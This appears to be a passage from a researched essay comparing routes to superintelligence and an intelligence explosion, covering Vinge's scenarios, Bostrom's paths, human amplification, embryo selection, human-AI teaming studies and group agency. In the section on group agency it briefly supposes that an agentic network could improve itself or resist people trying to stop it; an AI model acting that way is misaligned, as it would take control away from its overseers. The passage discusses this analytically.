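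### The objections of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the essay from about a dozen scientists, philosophers and writers, and Vinge replied to them. Hanson himself raised the most serious objection to the runaway. He argued that faster or better thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises the world's output once, and growth may then continue at its earlier rate. A runaway requires the growth rate itself to keep rising. Hanson pointed out that average IQ scores had risen for a century, and that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up. The engineers' design problems had become harder as the engineers improved.

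This evidence counts more against IA than against AI. The engineers who used better computers to design better computers were already following the path that Vinge recommended. They kept up an exponential trend but did not make it steeper. Hanson's examples are weaker evidence about what would happen if machines replaced the engineers altogether.

The philosopher Max More doubted that superhuman AI would quickly follow human-level AI. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. This comparison is weak because a brain is much harder to modify than a program. More had a stronger argument when he questioned how fast the world would change. Vinge had written of a transformed world "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. More replied that even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments, raise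 money and work with slower people and organizations. He thought the most likely route was closer integration of people and machines, and that superintelligence could then spread widely and quickly. He expected a surge in progress but no discontinuity. His argument connects the route to locality, since gains from tools many people can use are harder for one project to keep to itself.

Most of the commentators' criticism concerned another claim, that people could know nothing about a world with superhuman minds in it. Bostrom separated this claim from two others, that progress would become extremely fast and that superintelligence would exist. He thought people might predict a good deal from the first superintelligence's values, which its creators could influence. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that the laws of physics and computation would limit any mind, however intelligent. These are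 good reasons to doubt that the future is wholly unknowable, but they are not arguments against the routes or the runaway.

Vinge still leaned toward unknowability but had come to find a less alien kind of superhuman more plausible. At its top level, such a mind might not think much more deeply than a person does, but it would draw on an internal society far more complicated than ours, which would give it extraordinarily good intuition.

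Vinge also raised an objection, which he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. It holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware it runs on. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness. If hardware power doubled every two years, effectiveness would grow linearly, and exponential progress in chips would produce no explosion in what people can do with them. Vinge offered this as the explanation that analysts in 2050 might give if the singularity had not happened, without claiming that it was true.

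He suggested judging which future was coming by how programmers built large systems. If they kept engineering them step by step, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, the singularity was likely on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best compared to animals. Neural networks, which developers train instead of programming line by line, are much closer to the second description. This gives his forecast some support, but it shows only that one obstacle he feared has not stopped progress so far.

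### The five scenarios of 2008

Vinge returned to the subject in *Signs of the Singularity*, an essay for a 2008 issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He stood by his forecast that the singularity would come by 2030 if no catastrophe prevented it, and he now expected some combination of five scenarios. Three of them match computers, interfaces and biology on the 1993 list, and he called these the AI, IA and Biomedical scenarios. The other two came from dividing up the networks:

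- In the Internet scenario, humanity together with its networks, computers and databases becomes the superhuman being.
- In the Digital Gaia scenario, the superhuman being is the network of embedded microprocessors, the small computers inside everyday objects. Its definition does not mention people at all.

Vinge had hinted at Digital Gaia in 1993, when he wrote that if embedded systems were everywhere, our artifacts as a whole might seem to have suddenly awakened. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he asked separately what would happen if the Internet came alive and what would happen if "fine-grained distributed systems" were aggressively successful. The Internet in the first scenario includes billions of human minds, whereas the distributed systems in the second could in principle become intelligent with no human thinking in them.

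IA also became narrower. In 1993 it covered both networks and interfaces, but the 2008 IA scenario was about people with better interfaces, such as a display that overlays search results and mathematical models on whatever the wearer sees. Vinge thought this goal was near.

The requirement for a network also changed, more subtly. In 1993 a network had to "wake up", which suggests consciousness, or at least something sudden. In the 2008 definitions, which Gizmodo reprinted, it has to become "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". Performance is easier to measure than wakefulness, but the new wording does not say how effective a network must be or who would judge it.

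In the 2005 talk, Vinge imagined an Internet with "unquestioned life and intelligence". By 2008 he thought a pure Internet scenario was the most likely to leave people arguing over whether the singularity had happened, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. He thought Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because the everyday world would have become so strange.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing in the same issue, raised the possibility that some kind of general AI already existed on Google's servers without anyone knowing. In 2007 he had asked Google's Peter Norvig whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, and Norvig said it had not. His answer is only mild evidence against a hidden AI, since neither man had said what such a property would look like.

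The new definitions describe a level of intelligence that a network might reach, but not a feedback that would make it more intelligent after that. A superhuman Internet could in principle stay about as intelligent as it was when it passed the human level.

### Later lists

Three later works classify the possibilities differently. In 2012 Amnon Eden and colleagues edited *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays by supporters and critics, and divided the subject into two scenarios. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists the paths to superintelligence separately from the forms it could take. In *From AGI to ASI*, Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider how AI might advance from the level of a typical human to far beyond that of large organizations. The table compares these lists with Vinge's and matches them with the four questions about route, driver, carrier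 and locality.

| Author and year | Categories | Main question | Entries that answer a different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Computers; networks with their users; intimate interfaces; biology | Route | Computers and networks are carriers |
| Vinge, 2008 | AI; IA; Biomedical; Internet; Digital Gaia | Route | Internet and Digital Gaia are carriers |
| Eden and colleagues, 2012 | Machine superintelligence; enhanced humans | Carrier | Machine superintelligence comes with a driver, Good's runaway |
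| Bostrom, 2014 (paths) | AI; brain emulation; biological enhancement; brain-computer interfaces; networks and organizations | Route | Networks and organizations are carriers |
| Bostrom, 2014 (forms) | Speed; collective; quality | None of the four (the forms are ways of surpassing people) | Collective superintelligence is a carrier |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Scaling; new paradigms; groups of agents; recursive improvement | Route | Groups are carriers, and recursive improvement is a driver |

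None of the lists sorts by locality, although both one project and many could follow almost any of these routes.

#### Eden and colleagues

Eden and colleagues describe two scenarios. In the first, software-based minds repeatedly improve themselves and become superintelligent, as Good described. In the second, technology amplifies human abilities until a posthuman race emerges. The scenarios differ mainly in whether the greater intelligence belongs to a machine or an altered human being.

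The two scenarios look more different than they are, however, because the machine scenario also includes a driver, self-improvement. The philosopher David Pearce, who contributed to the volume, describes a "biointelligence explosion" in which people rewrite their own genetic code and use their improved minds to rewrite it again. This is the feedback Good described, but in people rather than machines. Pearce's scenario therefore doesn't fit a division in which only the machine scenario involves self-improvement.

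This division has no separate category for networks. One of Vinge's original four possibilities was a superhuman community of ordinary people and ordinary programs, which is neither a superintelligent machine nor a race of enhanced humans.

#### Bostrom's paths and forms

Bostrom's five paths are close to Vinge's list. The main addition is whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a particular brain in detail and run a working copy of it on a computer. Like Vinge, he took the existence of several paths as a reason to expect people to reach superintelligence eventually. He thought the AI path would probably reach it first, and expected better networks and organizations to bring more gradual gains. He also thought the Internet would most plausibly become intelligent, if it ever did, through many people improving its software for years until it amounted to an AI. The network path would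 then merge with the AI path.

His three forms concern what a superintelligence would be like:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything that a human mind can do, but much faster. In his example, a brain emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general fields, is vastly better than that of any existing system.
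- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Speed and quality correspond closely to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. The collective form differs from the other two because Bostrom defines it partly by what it consists of. The three forms are not exclusive, since a group of minds could also be extremely fast, and Bostrom allowed that it might become a single mind of higher quality if its members worked together closely enough.

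In 1998 he excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition, partly because he did not consider them intellects. Under his 2014 definition, which allows a collective form, a group can qualify through performance alone. Today's companies fall short only because they do not perform well enough, and better technology could change that.

Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. If so, which form comes first affects how the transition goes more than what is ultimately possible. He devoted separate chapters to the speed of an intelligence explosion and to whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. The book as a whole therefore comes closer than any of the individual lists to separating the four questions.

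#### Genewein and colleagues

Genewein and colleagues start later than Vinge did. They suppose that a machine has already reached roughly the level of a median human, and ask how AI might go from there to superintelligence. Their four pathways therefore do not include enhanced brains or intimate interfaces between humans and computers.

The first pathway is scaling, which means using more computing power, larger models and more data. Each year, hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which the authors round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, though they stress that each of the three figures is uncertain. It is also unclear how much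 the extra computing power would increase intelligence.

The second pathway is a change of paradigm, such as a completely new architecture or way of training. The authors think such changes are nearly impossible to forecast. Researchers may pursue them harder if scaling stops working.

In the third pathway, many human-level AI agents form groups, such as fully automated corporations, that can do what no single agent could. People might design these groups, or market forces might produce them without a plan. This pathway is uncertain mainly because scientists poorly understand how new abilities emerge from many interacting agents.

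The fourth pathway is recursive improvement. The authors think it might lead to explosive growth or might fade fairly quickly, for instance if methods of checking results cannot keep up. There is no historical precedent on which they could base a forecast.

This list includes both a carrier of intelligence and a driver of its growth. A group of agents might have superhuman intelligence, and recursive improvement is a process that might keep raising it. Both may well contribute to superintelligence, and the agents may direct the improvement themselves, much as a company's employees may decide how to reinvest its profits.

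The authors expect progress on several pathways in parallel, with advances on one helping the others. The pathways also overlap. One of the three kinds of recursive improvement that the authors distinguish works through the division of labor within groups. Scaling can also contribute to groups, because running more copies of a model does not make any copy smarter, but the copies could form an organization that is much more capable than its members.

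Their definition of superintelligence makes the distinction between one mind and many even less important. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They chose such a demanding standard partly to avoid having to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives, and they allow that one superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

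The two scenarios at the center of the singularity debate are thus listed separately, but that isn't evidence that they would be separate events. If a laboratory had many copies of one model work together on the model's successor, it would be following three of the four pathways at once, namely scaling, groups and recursive improvement.

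## Human minds improved by technology

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would be an easier way to reach superhumanity than building intelligence from scratch. Even if he was right, amplification might only start an intelligence explosion, for instance by producing people smart enough to build self-improving AI. To drive the explosion, improved people would have to keep improving people further, without the gains shrinking too fast. Two works from the early 1960s describe people and computers thinking together, and one proposes such a cycle of improvement.

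### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that computers help people formulate problems as well as solve them. In 1957 he had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into preparation, such as searching, calculating and plotting. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech in noise, he spent several hours converting the data into a common form, then took only a few seconds to see what he needed. He wanted computers to do this preparatory work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

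Licklider's 85% figure comes from one person, as he admitted, but it allows a rough estimate of how much such a partnership could speed up work. If a computer did that 85% instantly, 100 hours of work would take 15, so he would work about 6.7 times as fast. A better computer could not increase this speedup, because he would still have to do the remaining 15 hours of work himself. In general, if people keep a share h of the original work and do it no faster, the whole job can speed up by at most a factor of 1/h. This limit applies to speed, not quality. Licklider also noticed that he often chose problems because their clerical work was convenient, so a computer that did this work well might have led him to better ones.

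Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected an interim in which people and computers, working together, would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines could do much militarily significant thinking alone by 1980, which would leave about 15 years to use the partnership. Licklider said the 15 might be "10 or 500". He did not suggest that the partnership would build better versions of itself.

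### Engelbart's loop

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a thinker as a system made up of a trained person, the person's tools, the language the person thinks in, and the methods the person follows. He doubted that native intelligence was what held most people back, and expected that improving the other parts of the system might increase mental effectiveness as much as transport had increased mobility since the days of horses and sailboats.

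Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. Their success is easier to measure than that of most problem solvers, because a program either works or does not. His laboratory would also need a lot of programming, so it could use whatever it invented. He proposed "turning loose" a group of four to six people to improve their own ability to program, and told them to become good at whatever kind of programming their research required. The table compares his loop with Good's.

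| Step | Good's loop | Engelbart's loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | People build an ultraintelligent machine | A few programmers build simple tools for writing and changing programs |
| 2. First gain | The machine designs better machines than people can | The programmers write programs faster and understand complicated ones sooner |
| 3. Feedback | A better machine becomes the designer | The same programmers use the new tools to build the next ones |
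| 4. Repetition | Each machine designs its successor | Easy improvements come first and help with the harder ones |
| 5. Use by others | People leave their intellectual work to machines | A separate team turns the tools into systems for other professions |

Both loops feed the product back into the process that made it. They differ in the third step, where Good's loop replaces the designer and Engelbart's leaves the designer's brain unchanged. A better tool can take over some of the designer's work, but anything the tool cannot do still takes as long as before.

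Engelbart thought the first phase of this research could "probably spiral upwards indefinitely". Improvement can continue indefinitely without becoming an explosion. If the first round adds one unit of effectiveness, the second adds half a unit, the third adds a third of a unit and so on, the total eventually passes any given level. But the gains keep shrinking, and reaching ten units takes more than 12,000 rounds. Engelbart gave reasons to expect many rounds but did not argue that each would bring at least as large a gain as the one before.

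His laboratory went on to develop the mouse, windows and shared-screen conferencing, and programmers have run something like his experiment ever since, using software to write better software. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* describes how much has changed since programmers with 32 kilobytes of memory spent a lot of their time on compression and memory management. Software now handles most such chores, finds errors and tests programs. Using software to improve software works, but decades of it have produced steady progress rather than runaway improvement, much as Hanson observed of engineers who used computers to design better computers.

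### Embryo selection

Biology offers a way to change the brain itself. *The biological intelligence explosion* applies Good's reasoning to genetic engineers who create better genetic engineers. The speed of this process would depend on how large each gain is and how long each new generation takes to start work.

Embryo selection is the method closest to use. Doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body, a laboratory reads DNA from a few cells of each embryo, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated how much this could raise intelligence. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports a simulation of 10 million couples in which the best of ten embryos was on average 11.5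 IQ points above a randomly chosen one.

That result depends mainly on Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions that the relevant genetic differences among a couple's possible children have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points and that the test measures these differences perfectly. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Each additional embryo adds less. The best of a hundred would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 19 points, which is only about 7 more than the best of ten.

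Real tests are far from perfect, and even their theoretical limit is disputed. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which reflects the state of the art in 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points. It assumed that common genetic variants could explain at least a third of the differences in intelligence scores. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a much lower figure, 14%, from a large study of siblings. Sibling comparisons are the right test here because parents choose among siblings, and some of a score's predictive power across a whole population comes from differences between families. At 14%, the most that choosing among ten embryos could add is about 6 points. The scores available at the time explained only 4.9%, which would reduce the gain to between 3 and 4 points, because the gain rises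 with the square root of the percentage explained.

Estimates for scores that laboratories can use are similarly modest. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) predicts that the top-scoring embryo would be about 2.5 points above the average, but stresses that the adult's intelligence could still fall almost anywhere in a wide range. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, the company Heliospect was the first to sell embryo selection specifically for enhancement, with an expected gain of 3 to 7 points that depends mostly on the number of embryos. These are all predictions, and nobody has yet followed children selected for intelligence into adulthood.

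Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought much larger changes would be possible if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. If the eggs and sperm matured within six months, it could produce several generations of embryos before anyone was born. The laboratory would need many donors, or would have to use some of the selection to avoid the effects of inbreeding. The main technical obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first live birth from such cells.

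Each round of this procedure produces embryos with better genes, but there is no feedback to improve the procedure itself until the resulting children have grown up, trained as scientists and made a discovery. Selection in the laboratory could therefore make each gain much larger without making the wait between gains much shorter.

### Editing adults and connecting them to computers

In his chapter *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012), David Pearce expects inherited improvements to accumulate over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which he says would be too slow to count as a "BioSingularity". The explosion he describes therefore relies on adults repeatedly editing their own genes rather than waiting for the next generation. Software would simulate the effects of each edit beforehand, and better AI would make better edits possible.

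Pearce gives an example of what could go wrong. Scientists made mice better at learning by giving them extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor, but the mice also seemed to become more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the experiment might add a second edit to dull the pain, and then have to deal with that edit's side effects. Pearce hopes software will track such interactions, but he also says that proper long-term trials would take decades and expects people to experiment on themselves without them. Skipping the trials may make participants worse at research, while waiting for them would make the loop hardly faster than raising children. It's also unclear how much editing could do for an adult, since many of the genes that affect intelligence probably do so while the brain is developing.

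Pearce sees AI and improved human brains as partners, and expects humanity to be the "driving force" of the explosion. But if progress depends mainly on better simulations, its speed depends on improvements in software, and the improved brains are more a product of the process than its cause. Pearce can be right only if the edited minds contribute something to each round that the software could not have supplied without them.

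Brain-computer interfaces avoid genetics. In *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) implanted electrodes in a woman who had lost the ability to speak intelligibly and decoded her attempted speech at 62 words per minute, with about one word in four wrong. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) reached about 97% accuracy with another patient, at a lower speed. Ordinary conversation runs at around 150 words per minute, so the devices bring patients closer to what most people can already do. If a word carries roughly ten bits of information, 62 words per minute is about 10 bits per second, a tenth of the rate Vinge considered feasible in 1993.

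Faster links between brains and computers would not necessarily make healthy people more intelligent. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. People reading a difficult proof are seldom short of incoming data, and if an implant delivered the proof faster, they would still have to understand it. An interface that took over part of the understanding would help more, but the computer would then be doing that part of the thinking.

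### Twenty-five years and six months

The most obvious disadvantage of biological enhancement is that each cycle takes longer. Suppose a human generation takes 25 years, a new AI model appears every six months, and each generation or model is 10% better than the last at designing its successor. After 25 years, people would have improved by a factor of 1.1, and AI, after 50 models, by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

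Larger gains per generation would not easily make up for the slower pace of human improvement. If each human generation were twice as capable as the last, AI models that went through 50 rounds of improvement in the same time would keep up with gains of only 1.4% per round, since 1.014⁵⁰ is about 2.

The example assumes that every model contributes to the next one and that the gains do not shrink, so it doesn't show that AI will improve this way. Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about both assumptions. If people do nearly all the work on each new model, then 50 models in 25 years are products of human research and little evidence of self-improvement. The units are also doubtful, because a gain of 10 IQ points is not a 10% gain in the ability to do genetics.

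The comparison also does not count against amplification in general, because the 25 years apply only to changes that children inherit. A group like Engelbart's could improve its tools every few weeks, faster than most companies release AI models. But the people using those tools would remain on the 25-year cycle, so the overall speed of improvement would depend on how much of the work still needed them.

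### What happens when people work with machines

Vinge proposed chess as one area where people and computers could work together, and it has the longest record of such work. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. It ended in a 3–3 draw, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in games without computers. The computers had removed Kasparov's advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov later credited their win to their skill in managing the machines.

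For perhaps 15 or 20 years, a person and a computer together played chess better than either alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one will usually choose a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, almost all games now end in draws, so any human contribution is hard to see. Licklider had expected partnerships between people and computers in general to be temporary.

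Experiments in other fields show a related pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone but worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by a small but clear margin of 0.23 standard deviations.

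Results varied widely around the average. Combinations gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can tell when to trust a machine's answer, while people who are worse than the machine tend to overrule it at the wrong times. Combinations also lost on decisions, such as judging whether an image is fake. They did better on tasks that involved creating something, though only about a tenth of the effects came from such tasks. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so few involved systems like today's AI agents.

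A later medical trial fits the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave difficult cases to 50 doctors, half of whom could use the language model GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 gained almost nothing from a tool that was better than they were at this test, although training in its use might have changed that.

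People assisted by AI usually did better than people without it, so these results do not rule out amplification. But they count against the assumption that a person plus a machine must be at least as good as the machine alone. If AI keeps improving and people don't, adding a person to each decision will make the outcome worse on more and more tasks.

The most relevant evidence on Engelbart's loop comes from programmers, the group he wanted to augment first. In separate 2026 studies, He and colleagues and Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that developers' output rose less than their activity when they used AI. This is roughly what one would expect from Licklider's arithmetic. When a tool speeds up coding, there is more code to review, test and fit together, and someone must still decide what is worth building. The gap might narrow as AI takes on these tasks too, but counting lines or code changes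 clearly overstates the loop's speed.

### When the tool does most of the work

*The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* predicts that machines will take over more and more programming, including changes to their own source code. On this view, Engelbart's loop, in which people use a tool to improve the tool, gradually turns into Good's, in which the tool improves itself. There may be no particular day on which one replaces the other.

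Licklider had already described what such a partnership might look like near its end. He noted that in some large military and information systems of his day, human operators mainly did what engineers had failed to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and did not count them as symbiotic. An AI project in which people only supplied missing pieces would fit this description, and it would be odd to say it amplified human intelligence.

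But people may still limit the speed of a project even when a tool does most of the work. By the 1/h rule, if people keep half of the original work, the project can go at most twice as fast as before. If they keep a tenth, the limit is ten times, and if they keep a hundredth, it is a hundred times. Going from 90% to 99% automation therefore raises the limit far more than going from nothing to 90%. A loop could be mostly automated and still move at a human pace, even inside an AI laboratory.

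Defenders of amplification can reply that judgment will remain with people, who must choose the goals and decide which results matter. The history of chess is a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument. In 1998 people thought the player contributed strategic judgment and the machine calculation, but programs later became better than people at both. But chess has fixed rules, and every game ends with a result. A choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong, which makes it harder to train a machine to choose well and harder for people to know when to defer to it.

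Human judgment could also limit the process if people insist on approving each step, even when a machine would choose better, because they distrust its aims or want to remain in charge. That limit would be a policy, so it could last as long as people accepted slower progress, however capable the machines became.

Amplifying human intelligence, through better tools or better brains, could start an intelligence explosion more easily than it could drive one. It might help people build a self-improving AI system sooner. For amplification to remain the driver, people would have to keep getting faster or better at their share of the work, and embryo selection currently offers only a few IQ points per generation. If machines come to do almost all the work of improving AI, the driver is recursive self-improvement instead.

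Another way to get more human judgment is to add people. In a fictional demonstration in Engelbart's report, a researcher claims that three people working together through computers are more than three times as effective as one person working alone with a computer, and perhaps ten times as effective as three people without computers. Engelbart invented the numbers, but he seriously expected that computers might do more for groups than for individuals.

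## Groups and networks as a superhuman intelligence

Engelbart expected computers to make groups of people more effective. Other writers go further and hold that a group can itself be intelligent, with abilities that belong to none of its members. This is already true in a modest sense of an aircraft manufacturer, whose thousands of employees and suppliers routinely design and build airliners that no engineer could produce alone. But the manufacturer does not improve at an ever faster rate. A network could likewise be far more capable than any person without setting off an intelligence explosion.

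### The global brain

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen describes the global brain as a metaphor for the intelligent network that people form with the knowledge and technologies that connect them. Forerunners of the idea include the philosopher Herbert Spencer, the novelist H. G. Wells and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Heylighen finds three traditions behind it: the view of society or the planet as a living system, the effort to build a universal network of knowledge, and the expectation that evolution will produce a level of mind above the individual.

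In *Return to Eden?*, Heylighen (2013) accepts that technology will lead to an explosion in intelligence, but argues that the resulting superhuman intelligence will be a global brain spread across all people and artifacts on the Internet rather than in one AI system. He expects this network to grow so much within a few decades that it eventually acquires practical versions of omniscience, omnipresence, omnipotence and omnibenevolence, although he sees many dangers on the way.

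He attributes this growth to accelerating progress in information and communication technology, but it is unclear what drives that progress. If engineers would have produced the same chips and connections anyway, the global brain merely benefits from progress that has another cause. A runaway would require the network's greater intelligence to speed up improvements in the technology. That is possible, since the network includes all the engineers, but it needs a separate argument.

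### Self-improvement and contact with the world

Much of the case for the global brain consists of arguments against intelligence arising in a solitary machine. *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen's reply to Chalmers, argues that intelligence could not arise in a closed system because it depends on a rich exchange of sensation and action with the outside world.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) applies this reasoning to language models. He argues that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems, but that most human decisions concern people, markets, ecosystems and other systems about which reliable information is scarce. A machine with good crime statistics might find rough patterns in where crimes occur, but no amount of reasoning would let it predict who will commit which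 crime and when.

He adds that language models have improved recently because they were trained on knowledge that billions of people had already gathered from the world and condensed into text. The models have now absorbed most of it, so further training on it will yield less and less. A machine that rewrites its own program may run more efficiently, much as it would on a faster chip, but it learns little about anything outside its data. Heylighen concludes that self-improvement on its own has diminishing returns. He thinks new knowledge will come mainly from people working with AI, robots, satellites and scientific instruments.

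Diminishing returns alone do not show that improvement will level off, because shrinking gains can still add up without limit. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) also points out that a better system may make more valuable discoveries. Why the gains shrink therefore matters. If machines improve less and less because they lack contact with the world, their builders can try to provide it.

Chalmers gave roughly this answer in 2012. If a body and a culture are crucial to intelligence, people can give an AI system a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. His reply counters the claim that a self-improving machine must be a brain in a vat. However, a machine that depends on laboratories, instruments and human colleagues is already part of a network, as Heylighen would expect. So the two disagree partly about where the intelligent system ends and its surroundings begin.

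There is also a disagreement about speed that changing the definition would not resolve. *From AGI to ASI* considers a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. The paper calls it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus or electromagnetism. If AI must form new concepts and then test them against nature, it may advance only as fast as experiments allow. A global brain would face the same limit, because it could run many more experiments at once but could not finish a five-year clinical trial in a week.

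Heylighen's objection may be weakest for AI research itself. Much of that research consists of writing programs and running them on computers, which is close to the kind of problem he thinks computing power helps with. Self-improvement might therefore make AI much better at learning before a lack of new facts about the world slowed it down.

### What "waking up" could mean

Vinge's phrase about networks that "wake up" can mean that they become conscious, become agents with their own aims, or become much more competent.

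Whether a network is conscious matters a great deal morally, because people might owe something to a network that has experiences. But it would make little difference to whether a singularity occurs. A network without experiences could still design better computers and transform medicine, and being conscious would not guarantee that a network could do either.

Agency is easier to define. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) gives three conditions for being an agent, building on a 2011 book he wrote with Philip Pettit:

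- The agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A company can meet all three. Its accounts and reports describe its circumstances, its board adopts targets, and its staff act on them. List points out that economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them, and that some theorists of international relations do the same with states. He argues that if the best explanations need these attributions, there is a provisional reason to think that the goals and beliefs are real and not just a figure of speech.

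Many groups fail the test. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because treating them as one would not explain their behavior any better. Cooperation is not enough to make a group an agent. When workers go on strike or villagers jointly provide something they all need, List locates the agency in the individuals. But the members of a group agent may disagree bitterly about its goals, as long as its overall behavior still makes sense as that of one agent.

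Today's Internet is probably not an agent by this standard, since it is hard to name a goal that would help predict its behavior as a whole. A corporation staffed entirely by AI could qualify much more easily, and *From AGI to ASI* uses the same theory to describe such corporations as possible group agents.

A group can have either agency or competence without the other. A small town council may meet List's conditions for agency and still be less astute than its cleverest member. Thousands of laboratories that publish their results may solve problems that none could solve alone, even though they pursue no common plan. Agency would affect how a superhuman network behaved, because an agent could set out to improve itself or resist people who tried to stop it. But runaway improvement does not strictly require agency, since competition might push many separate companies to put their gains into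 better AI even if the network they formed had no aims.

A singularity does require competence, which raises the question of whether a group's competence is anything more than that of its members.

### Evidence from small groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this tendency in a single statistical factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks including puzzles, brainstorming, moral decisions and negotiations. In the second, 152 groups of two to five did the same kinds of tasks.

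Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Woolley and colleagues called the common factor *c*, for collective intelligence, and found that it was not strongly related to the average or highest intelligence among a group's members. It was higher in groups that had members who were better at reading other people's emotions, took more equal turns in conversation and included more women.

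Later researchers disputed these findings. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people in which individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for effects of turn-taking or the number of women. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed data from earlier studies and questioned whether the data supported a general factor.

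In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They did find a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill did. They had much more data than the critics, but Woolley was one of Riedl's coauthors, so the analysis is not an independent check on her earlier work. The original claim that a general factor exists now looks more secure than the claim that it is nearly independent of individual intelligence.

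Even if the *c* factor were well established, it would be little evidence about superintelligence. It compares small groups with one another, so a group can score high and still do worse than its best member would alone. It doesn't show that larger groups do better, and none of these studies tested whether groups can use their intelligence to become more intelligent. The research does suggest that cooperation affects a group's competence, so a group could improve by cooperating better as well as by improving its members.

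### The argument that the next leap will be plural

Evans and colleagues cite Woolley's study in support of a much larger claim, that intelligence has always come from the interaction of different perspectives. Their argument for an intelligence explosion made up of many minds can be set out in four steps:

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new and larger social units, not from better individual brains.
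2. Reasoning is a social process, even when it takes place within one mind.
3. Language models learned from the record of human communication, so they have taken over a social form of intelligence.
4. The next leap will therefore come from richer societies of people and AI agents, not from one enormous machine.

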